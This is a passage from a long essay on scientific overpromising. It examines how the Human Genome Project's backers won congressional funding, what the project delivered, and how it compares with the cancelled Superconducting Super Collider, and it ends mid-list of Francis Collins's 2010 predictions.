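# Overpromising to win research funding, from the Human Genome Project to later moonshots

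## The genome project, and how to tell an overpromise from a failed forecast

The Human Genome Project, an international research programme that ran from October 1990 to April 2003, worked out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. In the United States, it was funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research, and the Department of Energy. Its backers asked for about $3 billion and committed to producing a sequence. They also promised that the sequence would lead to progress against disease above all, along with a stronger biotechnology industry and some national glory. They delivered the sequence early. It is harder to say how many of the other benefits followed, or whether the project would have been funded without the larger promises. The same difficulty arises with later programmes that made their case in a similar way, such as Europe's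 Human Brain Project and the US Cancer Moonshot.

### DNA, genes and disease

DNA is a long molecule that carries hereditary information in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. The letters sit in pairs across its two strands, so geneticists measure its length in base pairs. A gene is a stretch of DNA that acts as a unit of heredity. Some genes hold the instructions for a protein, and many others help control other genes, according to *What is a gene?*, a guide for the public from the US government's MedlinePlus. An organism's genome is all of its DNA, and the human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. It contains about 20,000 genes, far fewer than the 100,000 the project's planners expected.

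Sequencing means finding the exact order of the letters. In the early 1970s two skilled researchers in the laboratory of Walter Gilbert, a Harvard molecular biologist, needed two years to read 24 base pairs. Gilbert's group and a British one under Frederick Sanger published much faster methods in 1977. Mapping is cruder. Mappers place landmarks along the chromosomes, the separate bodies into which a cell packs its DNA, so they can tell roughly where a gene lies without sequencing it.

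The main distinction for anyone promising cures is between single-gene and complex genetic diseases. Sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis each result from mutations in a single gene. Heart disease, diabetes and obesity have no single genetic cause; according to Genetics Home Reference's *What are complex or multifactorial disorders?*, many genes probably act together with lifestyle and environment. Single-gene disorders are individually rare, and The Jackson Laboratory, a genetics research institute, counts complex diseases as the major contributors to illness and death in both rich and poor countries. A genome sequence is most directly useful for finding a single faulty gene, but the diseases that kill most people are usually not caused by one.

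Finding the genetic fault behind a disease does not provide a cure. Scientists had known since 1949 that a defect in haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier, causes sickle cell anaemia, and four decades later they still had no cure. Robert Cook-Deegan, in *The Human Genome Project*, a history written as the work was starting, thought people drew too gloomy a lesson from this. Illness and death rates from the condition had fallen severalfold, and knowledge of the mechanism had guided some of the small improvements in treatment. Anyone making promises about genes in 1990 could have known about both the lack of a cure and this progress.

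### From Santa Cruz to the finished sequence

In the autumn of 1984 Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, wanted a project grand enough to attract a large private gift, and thought of sequencing the human genome. He held a workshop on the idea in May 1985, but no donor came forward. That winter Charles DeLisi, who ran health and environmental research at the Department of Energy, independently began planning a similar programme for the department's national laboratories. His office sponsored a workshop in Santa Fe in March 1986. The same month Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate, argued in the journal *Science* that cancer researchers now had to concentrate on the genome.

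At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that June, Gilbert estimated that the sequence would cost a dollar a base, or about $3 billion. Many of the molecular biologists there disliked the idea and feared for their own grants. A National Research Council committee then redefined the project to put maps and better technology ahead of mass sequencing and to include simpler organisms. Several sceptics on the committee came to support the project. By the time the committee reported in 1988, Congress had already given both agencies their first dedicated genome budgets, after much rivalry between them. The two agreed that October to coordinate their work, and in February 1990 they took a joint five-year plan to members of the congressional appropriations committees, as Human Genome News reported in *Five-Year Plan Goes to Capitol Hill* (1990). The project officially began on 1 October 1990.

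Progress was quick enough that the agencies revised their goals in 1993 and again in 1998, when they moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003. A private competitor, Celera Genomics, had started up a few months before the second revision, planning to sequence much of the genome in three years. In June 2000 the public consortium announced a draft that covered about 90 per cent of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. It declared the project complete on 14 April 2003, with 92 per cent covered and fewer than 400 gaps left. *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), dates the first truly complete sequence to March 2022, when a different consortium filled in the rest.

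Sources give different totals for the project's cost. The 1988 committee had also arrived at $3 billion, by proposing $200 million a year for 15 years, but that budget covered much more than human sequencing. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) put the final bill at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page add up to about $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003, apparently not adjusted for inflation, which would explain much of the difference. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* attributes the $2.7 billion to NIH alone. That looks like a mistake, since NIH's column in the department's table totals only about $2.8 billion before adjusting for inflation. The department adds that sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the money, so "the $3 billion genome" is misleading whichever total is used.

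### Technical goals and payoff promises

A technical goal is something a programme commits to producing itself, such as a map or a finished sequence. A payoff promise is a claim about the wider benefit that will follow. Cook-Deegan made much the same distinction between the project's technical objectives and its larger mission of improving health and creating wealth.

NIH and the U.S. Department of Energy's five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), contains both kinds of statement within about a page of each other. The agencies undertook to develop methods that could sequence DNA at $0.50 per base pair, and to read 10 million base pairs of human DNA in the process. They also wrote that the project would help medicine to "understand and eventually treat many of the more than 4000 genetic diseases", as well as many common diseases. The first two claims could be checked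 in 1995. It is hard to say when the medical claim could have been declared broken, because the agencies gave no date and no number beyond "many".

The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* page sets the technical goals beside the results, and the main ones look like this:

| Technical goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map with 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
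| Physical map with 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks | October 1998 |
| Sequencing at under $0.25 per finished base | Under $0.09 | November 2002 |
| 100,000 mapped single-letter differences between people | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
| 95% of the gene-containing part of the sequence, at 99.99% accuracy | 99%, at the same accuracy | April 2003 |

This is an impressive list, but it gives the goals in their final form, and NHGRI's 2003 announcement that the project had met or surpassed all its goals is true of those versions. The cost target had become stricter since 1990, but the sequence target had been relaxed. The 1988 committee had wanted the entire genome, while the agencies ended up promising 95 per cent of the part that contains genes. That change was reasonable, because nobody could then read the most repetitive stretches.

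The promised benefits had meanwhile grown. At the White House celebration of the draft in 2000, President Clinton predicted a revolution in how doctors detect, prevent and treat "most, if not all, human diseases". Anderson's *How the Human Genome Project shaped modern medicine* contrasts this claim with a more mixed record. The project had met its technical goals when it was completed in 2003, but the promised medical advances were still to come. On the day of completion, Francis Collins, who led the project, said that researchers could now speed up those advances.

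Cook-Deegan counted four selling points: tools against disease, American leadership in biotechnology, national prestige, and a cultural achievement that people would hail for centuries. He thought the first was a safe promise if it meant only a better understanding of disease. He doubted the economic promise, because a government that mainly wanted industrial growth could have funded instruments or manufacturing methods directly. He called the arguments from prestige and culture undecidable.

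### What makes a promise an overpromise

An overpromise is a claim stronger than the speaker's evidence supported at the time. The later outcome therefore does not settle whether a claim was an overpromise, and neither does sincerity, since people can overpromise in good faith. Three invented speakers, all addressing a funding committee in 1990, illustrate this.

An engineer tells a funding committee that the cost of sequencing has halved every two years for a decade and that she sees no obstacle ahead. She puts the chance of reaching 50 cents a base by 1995 at 70 per cent. Then the chemistry hits a limit and the cost stays at a dollar a base. Her forecast failed, but she did not overpromise, because she gave the committee her evidence and a probability that fitted it. About three in ten forecasts made at 70 per cent should fail.

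A hypothetical institute head promises in 1990 a cure for a common form of dementia within five years, though he has no candidate drug and no theory of the cause. In 1994 a chemist working on something else happens to find a compound that cures it. The promise comes true, but it was still an overpromise because nothing the institute head knew in 1990 supported it. A committee that judged only by results would fund him again, but not the engineer.

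The last speaker is hard to classify. She says that her programme will transform medicine for generations to come, but she names no disease, date or amount, so no event could prove her wrong. Whether she overpromised depends on what she let the committee believe. If a member asks whether this means cures in his own lifetime, and she smiles and lets the impression stand, she has in effect made a much more specific claim, which we can compare with her evidence. Without some record of that kind, her statement is untestable, and it would be a mistake to count it as a promise kept.

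Real cases are harder to classify. In 1985 scientists began saying that sequencing the human genome had become technically feasible. Cook-Deegan pointed out that it was not feasible even in 1990. They could fairly have said that the remaining problems looked solvable without a conceptual breakthrough. By the definition above, their claim was a mild overpromise about a technical goal, which the project went on to reach two years early. Cook-Deegan did not think it had seriously misled Congress. He also listed a 1987 prediction that sequencing would soon cost a few pennies a base, and called it clearly wrong. By late 2002 the price was under nine cents. Someone judging that forecast in 1991 could easily have disagreed with someone judging it in 2003, so it matters a lot whether the forecaster gave a date.

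Hype is a looser word, meaning promotional exaggeration of a result's or project's importance, certainty or speed, whoever makes it. A newspaper can therefore hype a proposal whose author was careful. A moonshot, named after the Apollo landings, is a large programme that its sponsors announce with one ambitious public goal. The comparison is as old as the genome project. In their position paper of October 1984, two of Sinsheimer's biologists wrote that the enterprise was in some respects, like the journeys to the moon, simply a "tour de force". They also acknowledged that it was not at all clear that the sequence would at first provide deep insights.

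Mission drift is a programme's movement away from the purpose it was funded for. Licensed drift is mission drift that a broad or inflated promise made easier to defend. An institute that took money to cure one childhood cancer, then spent it on a general-purpose database, would have to justify the change. If its founders had instead promised to transform medicine, its director could say that the database was part of the transformation. Revising a target is not drift in itself. For example, the genome planners tightened their cost goal in the 1990s, but they were still pursuing the same sequence.

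### Four questions, and the evidence for each

Anyone judging a programme that won its money on large promises has four things to find out:

1. What did its backers promise, and who exactly made each promise?
2. Did the promise bring in the money?
3. What did the programme deliver?
4. Did the promise later excuse a change of purpose?

Archives are the best source on who promised what. Memos, letters and hearing transcripts also preserve what the speakers knew, which the definition of an overpromise requires. Archives are weaker evidence of whether a promise won the funding. A historian can find a senator praising cures and then voting for the budget, but no archive records what would have happened without the promise. Case histories, which follow one programme over many years, are the natural place to look for drift, because they show the change of purpose and the excuses for it in order.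 However, writers tend to pick programmes already notorious for going wrong.

One way to check what a programme delivered is to score the dated forecasts made for it. A single miss proves little, as the engineer's case shows, but a long run of misses that are all too optimistic is good evidence that the promises were inflated. This method covers only people who were willing to name a date, so it can't test the vaguest promises. Economists can also put a dollar value on what a programme produced, but the estimate depends heavily on what they assume would have happened without it, and a large return would not show that anyone had grounds to predict it.

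Other researchers count promotional words across thousands of grant applications and compare the winners with the losers. This gets closer to the second question than any single history can, but stronger proposals may simply use more confident language. Interviews with applicants help explain their motives, as far as people will admit to exaggerating. Theorists build mathematical models of applicants competing for a fixed pot of money to work out when exaggeration would help an applicant win and what might discourage it, but they need data from actual applications to learn how often applicants exaggerate.

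## What the records show about how the genome project won its money

Congress first set money aside for genome research in a spending law that President Reagan signed in December 1987. Many of the best-known statements about what the project would do for medicine came later, so they cannot have helped win that first budget. Cook-Deegan's 1991 history is the fullest account of how the budget came about. He interviewed the main participants in 1987 and again in 1988, and copied the memos, letters and planning papers they thought had mattered most.

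He was close to the events. Between 1986 and 1988 he directed a study of the project at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office that worked for Congress. According to the acknowledgements in his later book, *The Gene Wars* (1994), he then worked from December 1989 to August 1990 at NIH's genome centre, headed by James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's double helix. In those jobs he would have heard a great deal from officials and committee staff, so he may have underrated the effect of press coverage. But he could also question the people who set the budgets within a few years of their decisions.

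### The first three budgets

To start a programme, an American agency normally needs an authorisation, which is permission from one set of congressional committees, and an appropriation, which is money from another set. The money covers one fiscal year, which begins in October. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides beforehand what the administration will request.

Charles DeLisi at the Department of Energy worked mainly through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In May 1986 he sent his superior, Alvin Trivelpiece, a memo comparing the genome project to a space programme, and asked for $5 million in the first year, rising to $22 million. The two men had discussed why their department lacked the standing in biology that it had in high-energy physics, and they hoped the genome project would change that. By 18 December 1986 DeLisi had an agreement with OMB for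 a four-year, $95 million project. The department's scientific advisers did not discuss costs until the following February, when they settled on $200 million a year. The department kept to the OMB agreement anyway, and asked for $12 million for 1988 and $18 million for 1989.

NIH sought its money more publicly. Its director, James Wyngaarden, was in London in June 1986 when he heard about the Department of Energy's plan, and he thought it was like the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build a bomber. As a member of the administration, he could not openly ask Congress for more than the president did. But in most of the Reagan years the president asked for unrealistically little for NIH, so the appropriations committees asked the director what he would do with extra money, in steps of $100 million. In early 1987 Wyngaarden put $30 million for genome research in the fifth of twelve steps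 and another $15 million in the eleventh.

On 1 May 1987 Watson and David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, informally briefed senior members of the appropriations committees. They mainly wanted money for AIDS, but Watson also backed $30 million for the genome. The House voted the full amount, but the Senate voted only $6 million. Senator Lowell Weicker, who had earlier chaired the Senate subcommittee for NIH, was less keen than his House colleagues, an aide of his recalled. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on the midpoint, $18 million, and cuts under a deficit-control law reduced this to $17.2 million.

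| Fiscal year | What NIH asked for | What Congress gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $30 million in answer to a House question, and $15 million more if Congress added enough to the whole budget | $17.2 million |
| 1989 | $28 million | $28 million |
| 1990 | $62 million, which the White House raised to $100 million | $59.5 million |

The White House's $100 million figure apparently came from sharing out money left over after OMB had removed other programmes, rather than from enthusiasm for the genome project. Committee staff ignored it and worked from NIH's own figure. During the last negotiations over the 1990 budget, one proposal would have moved $12 million from the genome project to programmes for homeless people. In each of the three years, Congress gave NIH no more for the project than the agency had requested.

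These sums were small by Washington standards, and the 1988 money was about 0.2 per cent of NIH's budget. When Cook-Deegan interviewed appropriations staff, they remembered little about the genome project, which had been one of thousands of decisions and not controversial enough to stand out. Elke Jordan, the first employee of NIH's genome office, calls the yearly appropriations process a "nail-biter" in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* and describes constant briefings for OMB and congressional staff. Both memories could be accurate, since Jordan's whole office depended on a budget line that the committee staff dealt with in passing. She credits the briefings and testimony with winning the money, but the staff's poor recollection suggests they hadn't needed much persuading, at least in the first three years.

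Supporters said the genome project's appeal had enlarged NIH's total budget, while opponents said it had taken money from other researchers. Cook-Deegan found little evidence that either view was entirely right. Staff at the institute that received the 1988 money privately estimated that $5 million of the $17.2 million came out of existing funds. Cook-Deegan thought the money would probably have gone to NIH in any case, because the committees largely let Wyngaarden set NIH's internal priorities. If so, the project's supporters persuaded Congress to let NIH spend money in a particular way, at little or no extra cost to the taxpayer. The proposed transfer to homeless programmes gives some reason to doubt this. Committees were looking for savings in NIH's budget, and a popular new project may have helped to protect it.

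### Two rival agencies and no patient lobby

Before the Department of Energy took an interest, NIH had several times declined to build a genetic map of the human chromosomes, and scientific review groups had rejected proposals for physical maps. The medical case for such maps had changed little in the few years before 1987, but the techniques had improved and another agency was preparing to do the work. On 2 July 1986 Ruth Kirschstein, who ran NIH's institute for basic biology, reported to Wyngaarden that an NIH panel accepted the Energy Department's lead but thought that NIH "must and should play an important part".

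The next year Kirschstein added up the grants that involved mapping or sequencing genes and arrived at $313 million, of which $90 million was for work on humans. She meant the total to show that NIH was already doing plenty. Many leading molecular biologists took it as proof that NIH had misunderstood what was needed, since they wanted a concentrated effort to build maps and tools that everyone could use. Watson complained to Wyngaarden that NIH had missed its opportunity. In early 1988, with the support of outside advisers, Wyngaarden finally told Congress that NIH was the right agency to lead.

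Cook-Deegan concluded that NIH would almost certainly not have acted as strongly or as quickly without the Department of Energy's push. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also credits the department with getting the project started, although many people considered the department peripheral to biomedical science. At least seven of the 14 scientists on the department's advisory panel had reservations about giving it a free hand, but they endorsed its leadership because they thought NIH was doing nothing and the project was too important to wait.

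The project's supporters in the Senate had their own reasons for backing it. Pete Domenici represented New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and wanted the national laboratories to have a mission that did not depend on the Cold War. At a meeting about the laboratories in May 1987, he asked, "What happens if peace breaks out?" A former NIH director suggested the genome, and Domenici's staff then helped draft a bill putting the Department of Energy in charge.

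Lawton Chiles of Florida chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded NIH. He had become interested in biotechnology when a university dean told him that genetic manipulation could move the frost belt 60 miles north, which would help his state's orange growers. Chiles thought Domenici's bill was unfair to NIH, and an association of larger biotechnology companies found that its members wanted a genome project only if NIH ran it. A compromise bill passed the Senate 88 to 1. The agencies prevented a House vote by signing an agreement to cooperate.

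Of the project's four selling points, leadership in biotechnology seems to have suited these senators best. Yet its effect is hard to find in the project's first NIH budget, because the Senate, with Chiles in that chair, voted a fifth as much money as the House.

Patients had almost no part in winning money for the genome project. Groups representing people with cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's disease or AIDS lobbied for research on those conditions, but none of them campaigned for it. The Alliance for Aging Research and a few other organisations supported the project in 1989, mostly through their leaders. Cook-Deegan thought the public still knew little about it three years after it began. If promises of cures had driven the politics, the people waiting for cures would probably have been more involved. Their limited involvement isn't conclusive, since concern about disease can sway members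 of Congress without any lobbying, but it does distinguish the project from most medical causes that did well in Washington.

### What Congress heard before it voted

Claims about disease were part of the case from the start. Just before Christmas 1985, scientists at Los Alamos sent DeLisi a memo praising the project's possible health benefits and its value for reducing international tension. Dulbecco made his case about cancer in *Science* the following March. In March 1987 Leroy Hood, a biologist whose laboratory developed sequencing machines, gave a House subcommittee what Cook-Deegan called a passionate vision of the project. The members gave much of their attention to the department's record in radiation research, and the hearing did not harm the genome programme.

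The most extravagant early claim on record dates from 31 August 1987, when Domenici held a workshop in Santa Fe about his bill. Norman Anderson, who had called for a national sequencing effort two years earlier, told him the man in the street would find it "really stunning" that the project might reveal "at one shot" the cause of some 2,500 human diseases. Anderson also predicted that historians would rank the project above the space programme and the atomic bomb, and that whoever first proposed it in Congress would go down in history.

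Anderson was overpromising, given the evidence he had. Researchers had known roughly where the gene for Huntington's disease lay since 1983, but in 1987 they were still looking for it. They had only just succeeded, for the first time, in finding any gene from its position on a chromosome. A complete sequence would make such searches much faster, but each disease would still need its own study of affected families. Anderson did at least speak of causes rather than cures, though his listeners could easily have missed the difference.

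Anderson's claim probably did not win the money, although he made it more than three months before the first appropriation became law. He was flattering Domenici, a senator who already supported the project and had introduced his bill. The Department of Energy's figure came from the OMB agreement of the previous December, and NIH's came from Wyngaarden's answers in the spring.

In 1987 other scientists predicted that a complete physical map of the genome would be ready within "a few years" and that sequencing would cost a few pennies a base. By 1990 the longest continuous stretch of DNA anyone had sequenced was only 200,000 base pairs, and the project did not reach its mapping target until October 1998. Cook-Deegan attributed forecasts like these partly to the fact that scientists have to ask for money years before they can do the work, so that the money is ready if they overcome the technical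 obstacles. He also thought that carefully qualified statements made bad sound bites and could confuse policymakers as much as deliberate obfuscation.

The failed forecasts don't seem to have raised or lowered the budgets. Congress kept increasing funding through 1990, while sequencing still cost far more than a few pennies a base. Members who read OTA's more cautious 1988 report would not have expected a cheap sequence any time soon. The report projected costs for only five years because OTA staff believed technical uncertainty made longer projections impossible, and they considered even estimates beyond two years highly suspect.

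### A modest promise and a political price

In February 1988 the National Research Council's committee published its report. Its members, many of them former doubters, promised only that a special effort over the next two decades would "greatly enhance progress in human biology and medicine". Maynard Olson, a geneticist who had joined the committee when Walter Gilbert left to start a company, recalled in *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine* (2017) that the committee had deliberately avoided hype and had not promised to cure cancer or revolutionise health care. He thought hype gave critics an easy target and did less to sell projects than many scientists believe.

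The committee was similarly frank about technology, saying that the necessary methods did not yet exist but that the broad outlines of how to develop them were clear. Olson knew that scaling up the methods of 1987 would fail. He also saw that if the committee made the task sound too hard, readers would conclude that it was too early to start, and if it sounded too easy, they would see no need for a special programme. The wording was restrained, but it was still meant to sell the project. Olson recalls with some satisfaction that the members chose the phrase "special effort" because nobody could be against one.

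His success with modest wording is only one case, and it is complicated by the press coverage. While the committee was at work, Gilbert and others were giving newspapers and magazines a more exciting version of the project. Members of Congress could have read the careful report with those articles in mind, so the committee's restraint may have worked partly because others were making bolder claims.

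The members were less principled about the budget. David Botstein, a geneticist and one of the committee's sceptics, had prepared options of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million a year, based mainly on the number of people and laboratories each could support. The smallest would have finished the project in 2025 and the largest in 2000. According to Cook-Deegan, Watson objected that the members would pick the middle option to seem reasonable, and suggested adding a crash programme at $500 million. After going around the table twice, the committee settled on about $200 million, the highest figure on Botstein's list, which Watson's addition had made look moderate.

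Olson remembers Watson's reasoning as frankly political. Critics would say a 10-year project was behind schedule almost as soon as it started, but a 20-year project would never win support, because people would call it premature. So the committee chose 15 years. Watson then said that a budget of more than $200 million a year would be a "fat target" when Congress reviewed it, but that with less "there will not be anything in Illinois". He meant that a project with sites only in California, Massachusetts and New York would have few friends in Congress. Perhaps a third of the states had universities that could compete for a share, and the budget had to be large enough to reach many of them after the big centres had taken their shares.

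None of this was an estimate of what sequencing would cost. Olson says the members had no idea what each base would cost, because they were counting on technology that nobody had invented. The familiar figure of a dollar for each of 3 billion bases therefore had little to do with the report, although it gives the same total.

Other groups arrived at similar budgets, which made the $200 million look more solid than it was. In February 1987, the Energy Department's advisers were discussing $20 million to $40 million a year when Hood presented a plan costing $200 million to $300 million. The figure shocked them, but they adopted $200 million after he asked whether the budget should drive the vision or the other way round. OTA's estimates began at $47 million and reached $228 million in the fifth year. Hood advised all three groups, and Cook-Deegan attributed much of the agreement to the small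 number of experts involved, who met constantly. He called the estimates fundamentally highly subjective.

### The claims that came later

In March 1989 Time credited Watson's testimony for Congress's generosity. Watson had testified the previous April that he saw "an extraordinary potential for human betterment ahead of us", and that the time to act was now. According to the magazine, his listeners were mesmerised and Congress "promptly" gave more than $31 million to NIH, the Department of Energy and the National Library of Medicine.

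The dates do not fit, because Reagan had signed NIH's part of the $31 million into law in December 1987, four months before the testimony. The $31 million must be the money for fiscal 1988, since the article gives a separate total of $53 million for fiscal 1989. The amounts roughly agree with this, as NIH's $17.2 million, the library's $3.85 million and the $12 million that Energy had requested come to about $33 million. The *Chronology* also places Watson's appearance at a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which dealt with legislation and not yearly budgets. He had no visible effect on NIH's 1989 budget either, because Congress gave NIH exactly the $28 million the president had requested. Watson may well have helped at the private briefing in May 1987, but he was supporting a sum that Wyngaarden had already named.

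Time also said that the Research Council's report had really turned the tide, which is more plausible, at least for the later budgets. When Wyngaarden testified in 1988, the chairman of the House subcommittee asked him how a request for $28 million fitted with the $200 million in the report. This let Wyngaarden say that larger requests would follow, and the next year NIH asked for $62 million. An administration under pressure to cut spending could have resisted, but the report had made that request look like a step towards an agreed figure. The report has the best claim of any document to have helped the budget grow, and its medical promise was deliberately modest.

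By this time many scientists were less modest. The same issue of Time quotes Gilbert calling the sequence the "Holy Grail of biology", and a research director at the chemical company Du Pont looking forward to a golden age of molecular medicine. George Cahill of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of research, said it was "going to tell us everything". Hood talked about sequencing for a penny per base. Wyngaarden, who had to ask for the money, said the project would make major contributions to understanding human health and open "new avenues for therapy".

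Daniel Koshland, the editor of Science, went further in an editorial on 13 October 1989. He first wrote that $200 million a year for work on many illnesses sounded cost-effective, since the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had spent $120 million in four years on one. He then turned to manic depression, schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. The costs and suffering of mental illness, he argued, "cry out for an early solution that involves prevention". He said that many of the people affected were homeless, and he compared continuing to warehouse or neglect them to buying iron lungs for polio victims at the expense of work on a vaccine. He ended by warning that it would be immoral not to use a great new technology to help the poor and the infirm.

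Koshland mentioned the genome project and the polio vaccine in the same paragraph, from which a reader would reasonably conclude that a preventive for mental illness was within reach. Nothing known in 1989 supported that conclusion. He didn't explicitly say that the project would prevent schizophrenia, and he conceded that such illnesses probably involved many genes and would be harder to work out than cystic fibrosis. But he overpromised by implication, in a way that is hard to pin down because he gave no date and named no treatment.

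The editorial also came too late to have shaped the budgets in the table. It appeared after the 1990 fiscal year had begun, and many months after NIH had drawn up its $62 million request for that year. President Clinton's White House speech came more than a decade later, in 2000. Both statements could have helped sustain support, but the early budgets are not evidence that they did.

Controversy among scientists was growing. In 1990 a biologist in Utah and another in California started letter-writing campaigns against the project, and members of Harvard Medical School's microbiology department published their objections in *Science*. Jordan recalls that her office received so many letters that it had to draft a standard reply. But most of the people the opponents wrote to did not want to stop the project. At a Senate hearing that July, according to The Scientist's *On Capitol Hill*, the project's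 officials faced a very sympathetic audience, and a prominent senator attacked one of the critics.

Comparing dates can rule out claims made after a funding decision as causes of it, but it can't measure how much the general hope of treating disease influenced people beforehand. Wyngaarden, the NIH director, is unlikely to have put the genome just behind AIDS on his list unless he had some belief that it would improve health. The records do show that the early money followed from the Department of Energy's ambitions, Wyngaarden's priorities and ordinary bargaining between the House and the Senate. On the available evidence, the more extravagant claims were probably unnecessary. A moderate claim that the project would help medicine might have been enough for the department, Wyngaarden and Congress.

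### A comparison with the Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider, a rival for federal money, offers a rough further test of this. It was a particle accelerator planned for a tunnel more than 50 miles around, south of Dallas. According to *The Life of the LHC and the Death of the SSC*, from the American Institute of Physics, the collider's backers promoted it as a way to restore American leadership in high-energy physics by finding the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent $2 billion.

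People often compared the genome project and the collider while both were seeking money. According to The New York Review of Books, opponents of each, in physics and in biology, both complained that it would divert scarce money from more important research. If a grand promise were enough to protect a large scientific project, the collider should have been safe. National prestige was a selling point for the genome project too, though Cook-Deegan had warned in 1991 that it was a tenuous reason to fund science. He thought it might have worked for the Apollo programme, when the American economy was far ahead of every other, but was unlikely to work in the 1990s.

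The genome project's backers promised to fight disease while the physicists offered only a particle, but that may not be why the genome project survived and the collider did not. The collider had several other problems. *When big was beautiful*, in the London Review of Books, put its price at $8 billion, enough to fund the genome project at its full planned rate for 40 years. Physicists told The Harvard Crimson that they blamed a Congress intent on reducing the deficit, where many new members had campaigned on cutting spending. A research summary reproduced by Grantome, a database of grants, adds that President Clinton's administration gave the collider only lukewarm support. The House had also expected at least a billion dollars from foreign governments, which offered much less. Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, notes that American physicists had obtained government money largely on faith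 since the atomic bomb, so they were used to less scrutiny.

The collider was one enormous installation in Texas, while the genome money went to laboratories around the country, as Watson had intended with his remark about Illinois. The genome project also did not have to build an expensive machine before it produced anything, and its maps would be useful even if Congress stopped paying, whereas half a collider would be useless. Walter Bodmer, a British geneticist, had made a similar point at the Cold Spring Harbor meeting in 1986, when he said that there was no good in getting a man a third of the way to Mars, but that a third of the genome could be very valuable. Jordan says her office used much the same argument when people compared the project with the collider.

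That was also a promise, but about technical results that Congress could check each year. With only one project that survived and one that did not, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. The price, the Texas site and the lack of foreign money would probably have put the collider in serious trouble even if its backers had found a way to connect it with curing disease.

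## What the genome project delivered in science and medicine

The genome project's leaders were good at forecasting their own technical progress, partly because they could calculate it. In February 1999 the public consortium had sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome and was aiming for a rough draft by the end of 2001, but Francis Collins, who led the project, wanted it by the spring of 2000. In *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, Collins (2001) described the calculation he took to a meeting of the sequencing centres in Houston. The five largest centres might produce 36 million reads a year, each about 500 letters long, and about three-quarters would be usable. That came to 13.5 billion letters, or four and a half times the length of the genome. A draft needed four or five times the length because reads start at random places and many of them overlap.

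The forecast was still risky, because sequencing centres had almost never done more than double or triple their output in a year, and some now had to increase it tenfold. By September 1999 they were well behind. But the directors reviewed production every month, and by January 2000 the consortium was reading 1,000 letters of DNA a second. It reached 90 per cent of the genome in June.

In his *Shattuck Lecture* to the Massachusetts Medical Society in May 1999, Collins promised the complete sequence by 2003, with 99.99 per cent accuracy and free public access within 24 hours. The consortium met the date, accuracy and access targets, but the 2003 sequence was complete only by the agencies' own definition. In 2022, researchers filled the remaining gaps using machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA. They added nearly 200 million letters, mostly repetitive DNA. The cells they had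 first used did not contain a Y chromosome, so they did not finish that one until 2023. On a literal reading of "complete", Collins was about 20 years out. This made little difference to medicine, because the missing DNA contains few of the genes that make proteins.

Collins also told the doctors that humans had about 80,000 genes, roughly four times the real number. He could plan the sequencing in detail without knowing what the sequence would contain, but he needed that knowledge to plan the medicine.

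### A patient in 2010

Most of the lecture was careful. Collins called the genetics of common diseases a formidable problem, and wrote that new drugs and gene therapies, "the real payoff", would generally need many more years of research. He then described a hypothetical visit to the doctor in 2010.

John, a 23-year-old graduate, has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for six years. His cholesterol is high, heart attacks run in his father's family, and his father died at 48. He agrees to 15 genetic tests for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent, and turns down ten others. A week later he gets his results:

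| Condition | Genes involved | Risk relative to average | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | HPC1, HPC2, HPC3 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | APOE, FAD3, XAD | 0.3 | 10% |
| Coronary artery disease | APOB, CETP | 2.5 | 70% |
| Colon cancer | FCC4, APC | 4 | 23% |
| Lung cancer | NAT2 | 6 | 40% |

Collins made up FAD3, XAD and FCC4 to stand for genes that researchers might find by 2010. John's doctor prescribes drugs to suit his genes, and the drugs bring his risk of heart disease down to normal. The doctor also plans a colonoscopy every year from the age of 45. Because of his lung cancer result, John joins a support group, and he gives up smoking.

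In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), the medical researchers Joyner and Paneth compared this story with what had happened since. Nobody had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six. Smoking multiplies it by 20 to 100, depending on the type of tumour, so John already had a much better reason to stop. They also cited a pooled analysis of 18 studies that did not support the idea that people change their behaviour when they learn their genetic risks.

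John's smoking, his cholesterol and his father's early death would have justified much the same advice without the tests, and cholesterol-lowering drugs were already on the market in 1999. Drawing on his experience as a cancer geneticist, Evans (2010) made a similar point in *The Human Genome Project at 10 Years*. He wrote that any practising physician could have predicted 20 years earlier that genetic risks would add little to a brief family history, a few questions and a set of scales.

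Collins presented John as hypothetical, and he was mainly trying to persuade doctors to learn some genetics, not asking them for money. But he gave a date and exact figures, and they fitted badly with the rest of his lecture, in which he attributed common diseases to environment, lifestyle and "the small effects of many genes". He cited no evidence that a single gene, NAT2, could raise the risk of lung cancer sixfold. The figures were an overpromise, even if he meant them only as an illustration.

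By 2010 Collins was director of NIH, and he chose a different set of predictions to be judged by. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, reproduced six of them from an old slide:

- predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions
- ways of reducing the risk for several of these
- many primary-care providers beginning to practise genetic medicine
- wide availability of genetic tests on embryos, with fierce debate about their limits
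- a ban on genetic discrimination in the United States
- continuing inequality in access to genetic medicine

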